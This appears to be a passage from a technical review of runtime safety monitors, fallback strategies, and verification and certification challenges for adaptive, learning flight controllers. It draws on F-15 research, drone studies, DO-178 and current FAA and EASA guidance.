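Aircraft have clear safety rules, such as limits on acceleration. Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, designed a monitor that warns a test pilot 0.25 seconds before the aircraft breaks such a rule. All their data came from simulations using a linear model of an aircraft's sideways motion, supplied by members of the US Air Force's test pilot school.

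In each run, the simulated pilot pushed the rudder one way for a second, then the other way for a second. The researchers drew the model's matrices at random from a known range, because a test pilot doesn't know exactly how a new aircraft will respond. A run was unsafe if lateral acceleration reached 0.5 g. They kept simulating until they had 50 unsafe runs.

The monitor takes the last three measurements, 0.05 seconds apart, and uses a linear formula to predict the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead. It then scores the predicted state y:

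s(y) = (distance to the nearest unsafe example)² − (distance to the nearest safe example)²

A low score means danger. To set the threshold, the researchers score each of the 50 unsafe examples against the rest. For a miss rate of at most 10 percent, the threshold is the 46th lowest of these scores. A new unsafe run is equally likely to take any of 51 ranks, so its chance of scoring above the threshold is 5/51, or 9.8 percent. With 50 examples, the method cannot guarantee a miss rate below about 2 percent.

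Unlike a one-class detector, this monitor has examples of failure from the simulator, so engineers can choose the miss rate in advance. But that rate is guaranteed only if the real aircraft behaves like a random draw from the simulated range. An aircraft with a jammed stabilator would fall outside a range chosen for intact aircraft.

Feldman and colleagues fitted the monitor to ten data sets and tested it on 500 runs. The miss rate stayed below the chosen level, and the monitor distinguished safe from unsafe runs better than every alternative except a simpler method, which predicted the lateral acceleration and raised an alarm when the prediction came too close to the limit. When engineers can write the rule down, predicting the relevant quantity may be enough. Nearest examples are more useful for rules that take too long to check in flight, such as those that require a full analysis of structural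 loads.

A warning of 0.25 seconds may be long enough for software to act, but a person takes about that long to react to a simple signal. This leaves a pilot almost no time to move the controls and the aircraft no time to respond.

### Monitoring conditions, inputs and model behaviour

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, divide monitors by what they examine:

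- operating conditions, such as position and attitude, which engineers can check against written limits;
- inputs, which software compares with the training data;
- model behaviour, meaning the network's outputs or internal values, which software checks for signs of an error.

NASA used speed and altitude limits to check the F-15's operating conditions. The West Virginia detector checked inputs, and the validity index and Bayesian interval assessed the network itself.

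The researchers tested one monitor of each kind on a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The operating-conditions monitor checked that the aircraft was inside a standard approach path. The input monitor used the same four image properties as DLR's drone. The behaviour monitor recorded the range of the network's internal values for correct detections in training, and rejected results whose internal values fell outside that range.

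Without a monitor, the network made an error on 20.2 percent of 2,212 synthetic test images. The table gives percentages of all images. The last column is calculated for comparison and shows how many errors one would catch by rejecting the same number of images at random.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Errors caught at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 4.1 |
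| Inputs | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 3.9 |
| Model behaviour | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 8.2 |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other, since together they caught nearly half of the errors. But the input and operating-condition monitors did hardly better than chance, so knowing that one of these images was unusual barely helped predict whether the network would fail. The behaviour monitor, by contrast, caught almost twice as many errors as random rejection would have.

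The ranking reversed when the researchers corrupted the images. With heavy random noise, the network was wrong on 81.6 percent of the images. The input monitor caught all of these errors, while the behaviour monitor caught errors on only 4.7 percent of the images. With light noise, the input monitor rejected 99.8 percent of the images, although the network was right on 68 percent. With one medium-strength blur, the network was wrong on 38.6 percent of the images, and the input monitor caught errors on only 6.0 percent of the images. The researchers conclude that the monitors reject too many correct results for use in safety-critical systems.

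The runway network doesn't change in flight, so the set of images it handles correctly stays the same. The conditions an adaptive controller can handle change as it learns, but a detector fitted before take-off still flags the data from a broken aileron as novel, even after the controller has learned to compensate.

### Warning, freezing, limiting or switching

If an alarm only warns the pilot, the adaptive controller keeps working, so a false alarm does little more than distract the pilot. The pilot can slow down or stop manoeuvring, which is sensible after most kinds of damage, but can't tell from the alarm what has gone wrong.

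Freezing the network's weights protects it from further bad data, which helps after a sensor fault but harms an aircraft with real damage. If the filter admits ten frames before the software freezes learning, the node in the earlier example will already have moved 65 percent of the way to its new value. If an aileron has broken, the controller is left with about two thirds of the correction it needs. If a gust caused the alarm, the controller keeps a partial correction it should never have had, unless the software also restores the weights from before the alarm.

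NASA could rely on a limiter without a novelty detector because limiting the network's correction doesn't require deciding whether the data come from damage or a disturbance. The limit restricts the harm a bad correction can do, but it also applies to good corrections. If a damaged aircraft needs a correction of 8 degrees per second squared and the limit is 5, ordinary feedback has to make up the other 3.

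Switching to a fallback controller removes the network's influence entirely. This gives the strongest protection against a network that has gone wrong, but it discards whatever the network has learned and works only if the fallback can fly the aircraft from its current state.

### When the fallback can still recover the aircraft

A model with one variable shows what limits a fallback. Let x be the deviation in angle of attack, in degrees, and u the control command, which can't exceed 10 in either direction:

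ẋ = a x + b u

a measures how strongly the aircraft diverges by itself, and b how strongly it responds to the controls. In this example, an intact fighter that is unstable without its computer has a = 1 and b = 1. Full opposite control reduces a deviation x only if 10b is greater than a|x|, so the aircraft is recoverable only while |x| is less than 10b/a, which is 10 degrees for this fighter.

The software has to switch earlier than that, because detecting the problem takes time. In the worst case, the faulty controller pushes the aircraft outwards at full command throughout the delay. For a delay of τ seconds, solving the equation gives the largest deviation from which the aircraft is still recoverable afterwards:

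|x| < (10b/a) (2e^(−aτ) − 1)

A conventional controller commands u = −Kx with a fixed gain K. This gives ẋ = (a − bK)x, so the deviation shrinks only if K is greater than a/b. The table shows how damage affects all three limits for a delay of 0.25 seconds.

| Aircraft | Recoverable deviation | Safe deviation with 0.25 s delay | Gain must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact (a = 1, b = 1) | 10° | 5.6° | 1 |
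| Controls half as effective (b = 0.5) | 5° | 2.8° | 2 |
| Twice as unstable (a = 2) | 5° | 1.1° | 2 |
| Both | 2.5° | 0.5° | 4 |

A conventional controller with a gain of 1.5 would stabilise the intact aircraft but none of the damaged ones. Even if the software switched to it immediately, any deviation in a damaged aircraft would keep growing until the pilot intervened. An adaptive controller that had raised its gain could still fly the damaged aircraft, and switching it off would cause the loss of control that the fallback was supposed to prevent. If damage reversed the effect of the controls, making b negative, the conventional controller would push the aircraft further off course.

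NASA's fallback on the F-15 was the conventional controller, which had very little gain margin left in the most severe canard test. NASA could also turn off the simulated failure, which would not be possible with real damage.

Engineers who calculate the recoverable region for an intact aircraft will therefore set the switch too late for a damaged one. A correct calculation needs a and b for the damaged aircraft, which the adaptive controller is still learning.

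### Learning when to switch

On a small drone, the fallback can be a parachute, which doesn't depend on the damaged controls. Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained software to decide when to stop the rotors and open the parachute. Their simulated six-rotor drone had to stay inside a box of airspace, and without a parachute the wind carried it out on about a quarter of its flights.

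Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trying actions and collecting rewards. Leaving the box carried a penalty of 1, and opening the parachute carried a penalty of α, which the researchers chose. If opening the parachute always kept the drone inside the box, and later penalties counted as much as immediate ones, the best policy would be to open it whenever the chance of leaving exceeded α. A low α makes the system cautious, so it abandons many flights. Raising α lets it complete more flights, but the drone leaves the box more often.

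Lazarus and colleagues reduced the simulator's more than 250 variables to nine: the distance to the edge of the box in three directions, the speed in three directions, the wind in two, and whether the parachute was already open. The software estimates the value of each action as a weighted sum of these nine numbers and picks the action with the higher value. They chose a weighted sum over a deep neural network because engineers can inspect and verify it more easily.

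Reinforcement learning normally tries random actions, which caused a problem in training because some actions can't be undone, such as opening a parachute. If the software acted at random on 1 percent of steps and opened the parachute half of those times, only 0.7 percent of 1,000-step flights would end with the parachute unopened. In the first attempts, the software opened it on every flight. The researchers solved this by first training the software on flights that used a simple rule, which opened the parachute at a fixed distance from the edge.

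The learned policy then consistently kept more flights inside the box than that rule did, at the same rate of parachute use. This is probably because a distance rule treats a drone flying along the edge like one flying straight at it. The tests varied the wind but didn't damage the drone.

A parachute can also land in the wrong place. *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022) compares opening it immediately with first choosing a landing site from a camera image. The software labels roads, buildings, trees and other features, then ranks sites away from roads. A monitor re-examines the best site at higher resolution, and if it rejects that site, the software tries the next. The drone opens its parachute where it is only if the monitor rejects every site. The study found this procedure much safer than opening the parachute immediately. An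 alarm here rejects one decision and leaves the rest of the system running, so a false alarm often results in only a slightly worse landing site.

### Planning so that a fallback stays within reach

The designs described so far determine when to switch to a fallback but don't change how the aircraft flies before an alarm. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) make the normal controller avoid states from which the fallback would fail. They use model predictive control, in which software repeatedly plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again.

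At every step, their software makes two plans. One carries out the mission using a neural network's estimate of the vehicle's position. The other is a fallback that uses only sensors that would still work if the network failed. The fallback must end in a recovery set, which is a set of states in which a simple controller can keep the vehicle safe indefinitely, such as being parked on the ground. Both plans must start with the same command, so if an alarm comes after that command, the vehicle can still follow the rest of the fallback plan.

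In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road with safe landing areas on both sides. The planner slowed down, kept the near side within reach, and committed to crossing only after it found a fallback that reached the far side. A controller that looked for a fallback only after its vision failed had to land on the road. Both drones had a perfect monitor, so the difference in outcome came from planning alone.

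Sinha and colleagues tested an imperfect monitor in a flight simulator, on an aircraft taxiing along a runway. The aircraft's vision network had trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings and was then tested in rain, snow and darkness. The fallback was to brake. They calibrated the alarm with 100 trials, using only the score at the first moment of failure from each trial in which the vision failed. Using one score per trial avoids correlated frames, and because the scores come from failures, the calibration limits misses rather than false alarms.

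They then ran 900 more trials. False alarms were close to zero even with a permitted miss rate of 5 percent. With a permitted rate of 10 percent, the aircraft never left the runway, and more than 80 percent of the trials in which it braked would otherwise have ended in failure. The system can't return to normal operation after an alarm, which matters less when the aircraft has stopped on a runway than when it is in the air.

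The method assumes that only the vehicle's vision has failed and that its controls still work as modeled in the planner. A broken aileron violates that assumption, so the fallback plan may no longer lead to the recovery set. To cover such damage, the planner would have to allow in advance for every change in the controls that might occur. The shrinking limits in the one-variable model suggest that the more changes it allowed for, the smaller the region in which the vehicle could fly.

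## What verification and validation of a learning controller must show

A civil aircraft can't carry passengers until an aviation authority certifies it. *Formal Methods and DO-178C* (Cofer, 2012) defines certification as legal recognition that a product complies with its requirements. For flight software, certification requires verification, which shows that the code meets its specification, and validation, which shows that the specification describes what the aircraft needs.

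Developers organise this evidence around DO-178, a document maintained by RTCA, an American association of aeronautical organisations. DO-178B, from 1992, was the edition in force during the F-15 project. Its successor, DO-178C, appeared in December 2011. According to AdaCore's *What is DO-178C?*, the new edition made modest changes to the core text and added supplements, including one on formal methods (mathematical proofs about software). Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, explains that the American authority, the FAA, also accepted other means of compliance but had not defined any, so developers generally treated DO-178B as compulsory.

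### The chain from requirement to test result

DO-178B describes the processes a developer should have in place and the records they should produce, which link requirements to code and tests. For example, the F-15's software had to disengage the network if the pitch rate exceeded 45 degrees per second. Engineers derive more detailed requirements from this one, such as how often the software reads the pitch rate. They trace each of these to the code that implements it and to tests, perhaps at 44 and 46 degrees per second, and file the results. They treat a requirement as unproven if it has no test, and suspect any code that no requirement explains. They should write the tests and pass criteria before the code, so that nobody can adjust the criteria to fit the results.

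NASA followed a similar process for the F-15's second adaptive design. Larson and colleagues describe a test plan built on "shall statements", each with its own scripted simulator test. A test conductor and a witness both judged whether the software had passed. The team wrote a discrepancy report for each failed test and classified the discrepancy as a required fix, a minor limitation or something a procedure could work around. Some discrepancies would have needed new flight software, but the team left them unfixed because it considered them minor.

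The engineers also ran the same check case in the original design model, in the C code generated from that model, and on the flight hardware connected to a simulated aircraft. This verifies that the flight computer calculates what the designers intended, but not that the network will learn the right correction. Similarly, Alexander, Hall-May and colleagues (2007) point out in *Safety Cases for Advanced Control Software*, a University of York report, that the program that runs a neural network could meet DO-178B's strictest level without anyone knowing what the aircraft will do, because that depends on what the network has learned.

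### Six items that learning makes harder

Jacklin reduces DO-178B to 25 items and marks six as harder for adaptive controllers.

| Item | Why learning makes it harder |
|---|---|
| Performance requirements | Gain and phase margins assume fixed gains, and no agreed measure replaces them |
| Software requirements | Developers know only roughly what the controller should do after damage |
| Verification plan | No accepted procedure shows that learning reaches a correct answer in time |
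| Test cases | Damage takes endlessly many forms, and the correct network weights may be unknown or not unique |
| Life-cycle data | Engineers tune controllers by trial and error and rarely document what failed |
| Certification plan | No approved plan for a learning controller exists as a model |

He considers the other 19, such as source code and configuration records, no harder than for conventional software. He includes the safety assessment among them, though he notes that it becomes more complex. This seems optimistic, because the assessment has to list every way the software can fail. A network can learn a harmful correction while its code works perfectly, and such failures are hard to list in advance.

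Some developers disagree with Jacklin and argue that existing methods can satisfy every item in DO-178B. He accepts that they could write all the documents. But DO-178B contains no measure of whether a plan is adequate. The FAA and an engineer it designates make that judgement, and in 2008 they had no certified learning controller to compare a new one with.

Learning also makes redundancy harder to use. DO-178B recommends two systems that calculate the same answer by different methods, so that a disagreement reveals a fault. But two different learning controllers could take different paths to the same end state, and would then disagree along the way even though both were working correctly.

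NASA commissioned further studies. Wilkinson, Lynch and Bharadwaj (2013), in *Regulatory Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, attribute the difficulty to requirements-based testing, which assumes that software doesn't adapt. They propose using mathematical models and formal methods to check the high-level requirements, set constraints on the system and supplement the tests. Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues (2015), in *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, discuss certification separately for each adaptive approach.

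The two F-15 designs differ in how a tester can check what they learn. The first learns corrections to stability and control derivatives, which a tester can compare with the derivatives programmed into the simulator. The second learns weights that have no physical counterpart, so a tester can judge them only by how the aircraft flies.

These studies left the matter unsettled. *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems* (Nguyen, 2018), a NASA presentation from ten years after Jacklin's paper, still has a section on certification gaps.

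### Writing a requirement for unforeseen damage

The requirement "The controller shall keep a damaged aircraft controllable" is not testable because it doesn't specify the damage, what counts as controllable, or how long the controller has to adapt. Listing particular failures, such as a stabilator locked 4 degrees from trim, makes it testable but restricts it to damage that somebody foresaw.

A better approach is to specify how damage changes the aircraft, whatever its cause. In the one-variable model used earlier, ẋ = ax + bu, the intact aircraft has a = 1 and b = 1, and commands can't exceed 10 in either direction. A requirement could read:

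*If a changes to any value from 1 to 2 and b to any value from 0.5 to 1, at any moment when the deviation in angle of attack is at most 1 degree, the controller shall bring the deviation below 0.5 degrees within 2 seconds.*

This covers both a broken aileron and a bent wing, provided their effects stay within the range. It also limits how long the controller can take to learn. With the worst combination, a = 2 and b = 0.5, a 1-degree deviation grows beyond recovery in 0.46 seconds if the controller does nothing.

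However, a conventional controller with a fixed gain of 5 also meets this requirement, halving the deviation in 1.4 seconds in the worst case. Once engineers have specified the damage precisely enough to test, they may find they don't need a learning controller. In one of their arguments for accepting the risk of an adaptive system, Alexander and colleagues require the developer to show that no other technique provides the same benefit.

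The case for learning depends on the drawbacks of a high gain. With a gain of 5, the intact aircraft becomes unstable if its control loop is delayed by 0.28 seconds, compared with 0.75 seconds for a gain of 1.5. If the intact aircraft must tolerate half a second of delay, its gain can't exceed about 2.5, while the worst damage requires a gain above 4. No fixed gain meets both requirements, but a controller that raises its gain after damage could.

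Damage outside the range, such as a reversal of the controls' effect, is still possible. Nobody can promise good handling after damage of every kind, but a requirement can still limit what the controller does. A full specification would therefore need separate clauses:

- on an intact aircraft, the response stays within a stated tolerance of the conventional controller's, with learning switched on;
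- after damage within the range, the controller meets the deadline above;
- after damage outside the range, its correction stays within fixed limits and the software reports that the error isn't shrinking;
- all of this holds for any weights that earlier flying could have left in the network.

The last clause is the hardest to test. The networks flown on the F-15 had 23 inputs in total. With one weight per input, testing only a high and a low value of each weight means 8.4 million combinations, before varying speed, altitude or damage.

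### Stability and convergence

Jacklin considers it essential to show that learning converges to correct values, stably and fast enough. But the correct values may not be unique. In his example, a network unit with six inputs needs data from at least six independent combinations of inputs to determine its weights. Sensors that measure nearly the same thing don't provide enough independent combinations.

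Suppose a controller's output is a weighted sum of two inputs, the second input is always twice the first, and the correct output is four times the first. The weights (4, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 2) all fit the data. If damage makes the two inputs equal, these weights give outputs of 4, 3 and 2 when both inputs are 1. A test that checked only the fit before the damage would pass all three sets of weights.

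Jacklin suggests testing the learning algorithm by itself on artificial aircraft models that have one known solution. Engineers could then measure how noise, small test movements and pauses in learning affect the result. This test would show that the algorithm works under ideal conditions, but it couldn't verify a network with more weights than the data can determine.

Lyapunov proofs are the usual mathematical evidence of stability. In the one-variable model with a conventional controller, V = x² changes at the rate 2(a − bK)x². With K = 1.5, the rate is −x² on the intact aircraft, so V falls and the aircraft is stable. If damage halves b, the rate becomes +0.5x² and the proof no longer holds. Jacklin raises this objection for aircraft in general, since the proof needs a model of the aircraft and damage can change the aircraft.

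He also objects that few engineers outside control theory can follow these proofs, so the officials who approve a certification plan may give them little weight. He doubts that Lyapunov analysis will ever provide enough assurance for certification, even though the theory is sound.

Jacklin reports that the high learning gains needed for faster learning often cause rapid oscillations when the sensors are noisy, so faster learning isn't a simple remedy for the missing deadline. Jacklin also reports that engineers find acceptable gains by trial and error in a simulator. This trial and error conflicts with DO-178B's principle of planning tests in advance.

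### Replacing gain and phase margins

When a controller's gains keep changing, engineers can ask how much the aircraft can change before control fails. Jacklin describes methods that divide the possible parameter values into an admissible region and a failure region. These methods then enlarge a set of variations around the normal values until it touches the failure region.

In the one-variable model, let a increase and b decrease by the same fraction r. A fixed gain of 1.5 fails once 1 + r reaches 1.5(1 − r), which happens at r = 0.2, so the aircraft can tolerate changes of up to 20 percent in both at once. With a gain of 5, the limit is 67 percent. A learning controller usually has no such formula, so engineers would have to find the limit by simulation, and it would also depend on how quickly a and b changed.

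Another option is to measure margins in flight. On the X-38, a prototype crew return vehicle, NASA added small movements at selected frequencies to the elevator and rudder commands and calculated the margins from the response in real time. The results agreed well with the simulator's. Jacklin suggests extending this method to adaptive controllers, but each measurement describes the controller only as it was at that moment.

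Xargay, Hovakimyan and colleagues flight-tested a different family of adaptive controllers. In *L1 Adaptive Flight Control System*, they too say that certification still lacks a key step, which is analysis tools for nonlinear systems.

### Simulation

DO-178B gives credit for high-fidelity simulation, and Jacklin considers simulation highly likely to be part of any certification of a learning controller. It lets engineers test how the network responds to failures, such as a broken wing, that would be too dangerous to cause in flight. They usually begin with a desktop model, then add nonlinear aerodynamics, the real flight computer and a pilot in a moving cockpit.

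Verification and validation must show that the simulator is accurate enough. In *Validating Uncertain Aircraft Simulation Models Using Flight Test Data*, Dorobantu, Seiler and Balas propose a statistical test that compares flight data with a simulation model that includes uncertainty, and they demonstrate it on a drone. Flight data are scarcest for severe damage, so the simulator is hardest to validate in the cases where the learning controller relies on it most.

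The number of runs needed to test every combination of parameter values is another obstacle. Three parameters with five values each need 5³ = 125 runs. (Jacklin gives 243, which is 3⁵.) Ten parameters need 9.8 million runs, which would take more than six years in real time at 20 seconds of simulated flight each. Random sampling avoids the full grid but can't establish very low failure rates. Jacklin mentions a target below 10⁻⁹ for systems without a backup. If that is a rate per flight hour, demonstrating it by the 3/T rule would take three billion hours without a failure.

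NASA therefore developed tools to search for failures. One tool, RASCLE, starts from a set of parameters and follows the direction in which stability falls fastest, so it can reach an unstable region in few runs. It can still miss other unstable regions. Another tool automatically groups the simulation results and identifies the parameter ranges most associated with failure.

### The Bayesian search for unsafe regions

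In *Towards Validation of an Adaptive Flight Control Simulation Using Statistical Emulation*, He, Lee and Davies use completed simulator runs to predict the outcomes of untried ones. Their predictor, called an emulator, is built from Gaussian processes, so its uncertainty grows with distance from the completed runs.

An ordinary Gaussian process assumes that outputs vary in a similar way everywhere, but a flight controller can change from stable to unstable over a tiny change in its settings. The researchers therefore use a treed Gaussian process, which splits the input space into regions and fits a separate process in each. To predict whether a run will fail, they calculate one value Z for failure and one for success, then convert them into a probability:

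P(failure) = e^(−Z_failure) / (e^(−Z_failure) + e^(−Z_success))

For example, values of 0.5 for failure and 2.5 for success give an 88 percent probability of failure. A search could place its next runs where the probability is near 50 percent, because the boundary of the unsafe region probably lies there.

He and colleagues tested the emulator on an early simulator of the F-15's second adaptive design. They ran the simulator 967 times with different control gains, damping and learning rates. A run failed if the aircraft became unstable before the simulation ended, and 569 runs failed. They fitted the emulator to 867 runs and tested it on the remaining 100.

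| | Predicted to fail | Predicted to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 62 runs that failed | 59 | 3 |
| 38 runs that succeeded | 8 | 30 |

The emulator missed 5 percent of the failures, and three of the 33 runs it predicted to succeed (9 percent) failed. Engineers could use it to find settings that need more simulation, but its predictions are too unreliable to replace the simulation runs.

It also predicted when a failing run would become unstable, with an average error of 34 time steps, or about a third of a second. The average covers only runs that actually failed, so it excludes errors from misclassified runs.

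The experiment varied the controller's design settings but kept speed, altitude and pilot input the same in every run. It shows which settings were unsafe in that one situation, but not which damage or manoeuvres the controller could handle. The researchers were still developing methods for drawing the boundaries of unsafe regions and choosing the most informative runs.

### Formal methods

Simulation samples an aircraft's behaviour, whereas a formal proof covers every case in its model. In the one-variable model, engineers could ask whether some gain K stabilises the aircraft for every kind of damage in the specified range:

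there exists K such that, for all a from 1 to 2 and all b from 0.5 to 1, a − bK < 0

The answer is yes for any K above 4. Tiwari (2010), in *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, verified an adaptive control method by solving a larger formula of this kind. He wrote templates for the assumptions and guarantees and solved the formula with the program QEPCAD. The result holds for that control method under those assumptions, so engineers still have to show that a damaged aircraft satisfies them.

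Model checking explores every state that a program can reach. It works with a finite number of states, so engineers have to round continuous quantities such as angle of attack. Jacklin warns that rounding too coarsely can hide important states. But rounding too finely produces more states than can be explored. With only ten levels for each of the 23 network weights, there would be 10²³ states before counting those of the aircraft.

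None of these methods covers all possible damage. Jacklin thinks engineers can close this gap either by narrowing the requirements until they can verify them or by monitoring the controller during flight. He mentions the Bayesian confidence tool as an example of such a monitor. But for a monitor to count towards certification, the developer needs an argument that connects its alarms to the safety of the aircraft.

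### Safety cases

A safety case makes that argument explicit by stating the developer's safety claims, presenting evidence and explaining how the evidence supports each claim. Conventional standards mostly specify the evidence and leave the argument implicit. In *Software Evidence in the Aviation Domain* (2015), Holloway, a NASA researcher giving his personal opinion, warns of "grave dangers" in emphasising evidence over argument.

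Alexander and colleagues divide an aircraft's behaviour into three regions: normal, abnormal but safe, and unsafe. The benefit of an adaptive controller is that it makes part of the unsafe region safe. Their central claim is that the aircraft gains this benefit without any increase in risk. To support it, the developer would show that:

- in the regions where a conventional controller is already safe, the adaptive one behaves the same, apart from differences too small to affect safety;
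- in part of the region where a conventional controller is unsafe, the adaptive one is safe;
- its damage-handling functions can't increase the risk in the regions that were safe before.

Engineers could support the first claim by running both controllers on the same inputs and comparing the results. To support the second, they would have to simulate damage, and the strength of the case would depend on which damage they chose. The researchers derived these arguments from first principles because no safety case for an adaptive flight controller existed, and they expected some of the arguments to need revision.

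Rushby, in *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems*, proposes checking the logic of such arguments by computer. His example is a pair of identical flight computers whose outputs a third component compares. A model checker found three exceptions to the seemingly obvious claim that a disagreement will reveal any fault. Both computers could fail and produce the same wrong output, they could receive different sensor data and still happen to produce the same output, or they could both receive the same wrong data. Rushby had to add assumptions that ruled out all three cases before he could prove that the pair either produced the correct output or signalled a fault.

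The F-15 novelty detector examines the same frames that the network learns from, so if a sensor error were small enough to look normal, the detector would miss it and the network would learn from it.

Rushby also proposes using the safety case to decide what to monitor. The case lists the assumptions that safe conventional flight depends on. Software checks these assumptions during flight and switches to the adaptive controller only when one of them fails. This reverses the fallback designs discussed earlier, in which the adaptive controller flies until an alarm is raised.

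### What the monitor itself has to prove

A safety case that relies on a monitor also needs evidence that the monitor works. The table lists what a developer would have to show for a novelty detector and what the published F-15 work provides.

| Property | Evidence needed | Published F-15 evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | A definition of the events to detect and the action to take | A general aim of separating failures from transients |
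| Data coverage | Normal flights throughout the flight envelope | One simulated 40-second flight |
| False alarms | A rate per flight hour, measured on separate flights | No rate |
| Misses | A rate for each specified kind of damage | Two failures, both visible in the scores |
| Delay | Time from failure to alarm, compared with the time available | No figure |
| Timing | The longest possible calculation on the flight computer | An estimate of how fitting time grows with the data |
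| Independence | Analysis of shared sensors, software and training data | Same input frames as the network |

The requirements have to come first, because the other properties depend on them. Alexander and colleagues ask that it be possible to tell from the aircraft's sensors when it is about to leave the region of safe control, and that the control system change mode before the aircraft becomes unsafe, with few enough false activations. Requiring only that the system detect novel data would be a poor substitute, since novel data can be harmless. Changing mode in time conflicts with limiting false activations, as it does in any persistence rule.

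The permitted false-alarm rate depends on what happens after an alarm. Suppose each alarm switches the aircraft to the adaptive controller, and one unnecessary switch in 1,000 causes a crash. Suppose also that serious damage occurs once in ten million flight hours and the adaptive controller would save half of the damaged aircraft. Then one false alarm in 100 hours would cause 200 times as many losses as the controller prevented. To break even, the monitor could give no more than one false alarm in 20,000 hours. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take 60,000 flight hours without a false alarm.

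Timing is easier to prove for a detector that doesn't change in flight, because its number of support vectors is fixed. The F-15's research computer had 400 MHz processors. If each kernel evaluation took 200 clock cycles, 800 support vectors would need 0.4 of the 50 milliseconds available per frame, while 400,000 would need 200 milliseconds and miss the deadline. A detector that refits itself in flight has no limit on its number of support vectors unless its designers set one, and it raises the same certification questions as the controller.

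The calculated risk depends heavily on whether the network and the monitor fail independently. If the network produces a dangerous correction on one flight in 1,000 and the monitor misses 5 percent of dangerous corrections, a dangerous correction goes undetected on one flight in 20,000. This assumes that the monitor is no worse on the flights where the network fails. If engineers developed both with the same inaccurate simulator, the monitor might miss nearly all the dangerous corrections, and the rate of undetected ones would be close to one flight in 1,000.

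### Does a simple monitor make a complex learner certifiable?

The argument for a monitor is that a short program is easier to verify than a network that keeps changing. If the monitor can always stop the network in time, the safety case doesn't need a proof of what the network learns. Engineers can verify a limit on acceleration or on the network's commands by ordinary methods, and NASA relied on such limits for the F-15's flights.

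The argument depends on having a safe controller to switch to. The conventional controller is safe on an intact aircraft but, as the one-variable model showed, not always on a damaged one. A simple monitor can therefore support the claim that learning does no harm to an intact aircraft. It can't show that learning will save a damaged one, which is the reason for having the learning controller, so that claim still needs evidence about the network itself.

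False alarms can also be dangerous. Rushby gives the example of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, in May 1997. While the pilots were recovering from a violent upset, the aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second. Software rejected the roll-rate reading as implausible, though it was correct, and reset a data bus, so the pilots lost their instruments during the recovery. A novelty detector could make the same mistake, since its data on normal flight contain few extreme manoeuvres.

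Rushby and Littlewood offer a way to calculate the benefit of a very simple monitor. They distinguish a system's reliability from its probability of perfection, which is the probability that it will never fail. A channel with 0.999 reliability may fail once in 1,000 uses. In suitable designs, pairing it with a channel that has a 0.999 probability of perfection gives a combined reliability of 0.999999, because the first channel's probability of failure can be multiplied by the second's probability of imperfection.

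This calculation doesn't help a statistical novelty detector. Its designers expect some false alarms and misses, so its probability of perfection is zero. A monitor that checks an exact condition derived from a formal proof could be perfect, if the condition is the right one.

Even such a monitor benefits less from the multiplication when it can activate an adaptive controller, because an unnecessary switch requires only the monitor to fail, however reliable the conventional controller is. Rushby reports that the monitor's perfection then becomes a dominant factor. Alexander and colleagues warn that a monitor with enough authority to override the controls may complicate certification, and in that case they suggest building the limits into the controller.

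Jacklin considers leaving the decision to the pilot, which would make the adaptive controller a pilot aid and might therefore allow certification at a lower safety category. He cites an autopilot on Cirrus light aircraft with a button that levels the wings, even from 75 degrees of roll. This leveling function isn't a learning controller, and its manufacturer certified it as part of the autopilot. If a learning controller had a similar button, a novelty detector would only have to advise the pilot. But if a deviation doubled every 0.2 seconds, as in an earlier example, the pilot would probably press the button too late.

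## What aviation authorities accept for systems that learn

As of autumn 2026, civil aviation has guidance for machine-learning models that stay fixed in flight, but no accepted method for models that keep learning. The main documents, most of them plans or drafts, come from the FAA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), and the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE. The European guidance and the draft standard exclude machine learning from functions whose failure could destroy the aircraft, which include much of what a flight controller does.

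### Rules, guidance and drafts

American regulations require any aircraft system, whatever its technology, to perform its intended function without creating an unacceptable hazard. The FAA's July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* states that these rules should be adequate for models frozen before flight. The problem is showing compliance, because nobody can trace a neural network's weights back to requirements in the way DO-178C requires.

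The roadmap imposes no requirements. For now, the FAA and the applicant agree on the criteria for each project in an issue paper, and the final criteria become special conditions for that aircraft. The agency planned to use this experience to produce position papers in early 2026 on particular uses of machine learning. It set no date for advisory circulars, which would describe acceptable methods more generally.

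EASA has gone into more detail in the 283-page second issue of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, dated March 2024. The agency calls the paper a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, although EASA staff can refer to it in a certification project. In June 2026 EASA opened a ten-week consultation on a third issue.

EASA has also begun to write formal rules. It published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to a notice from the Czech aviation authority (*Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, with acceptable means of compliance and guidance. EASA describes it as a response to the requirements of the European Union's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for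 More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. The AI Act is binding law, but manufacturers can't certify an aircraft against EASA's rules while they are still proposals.

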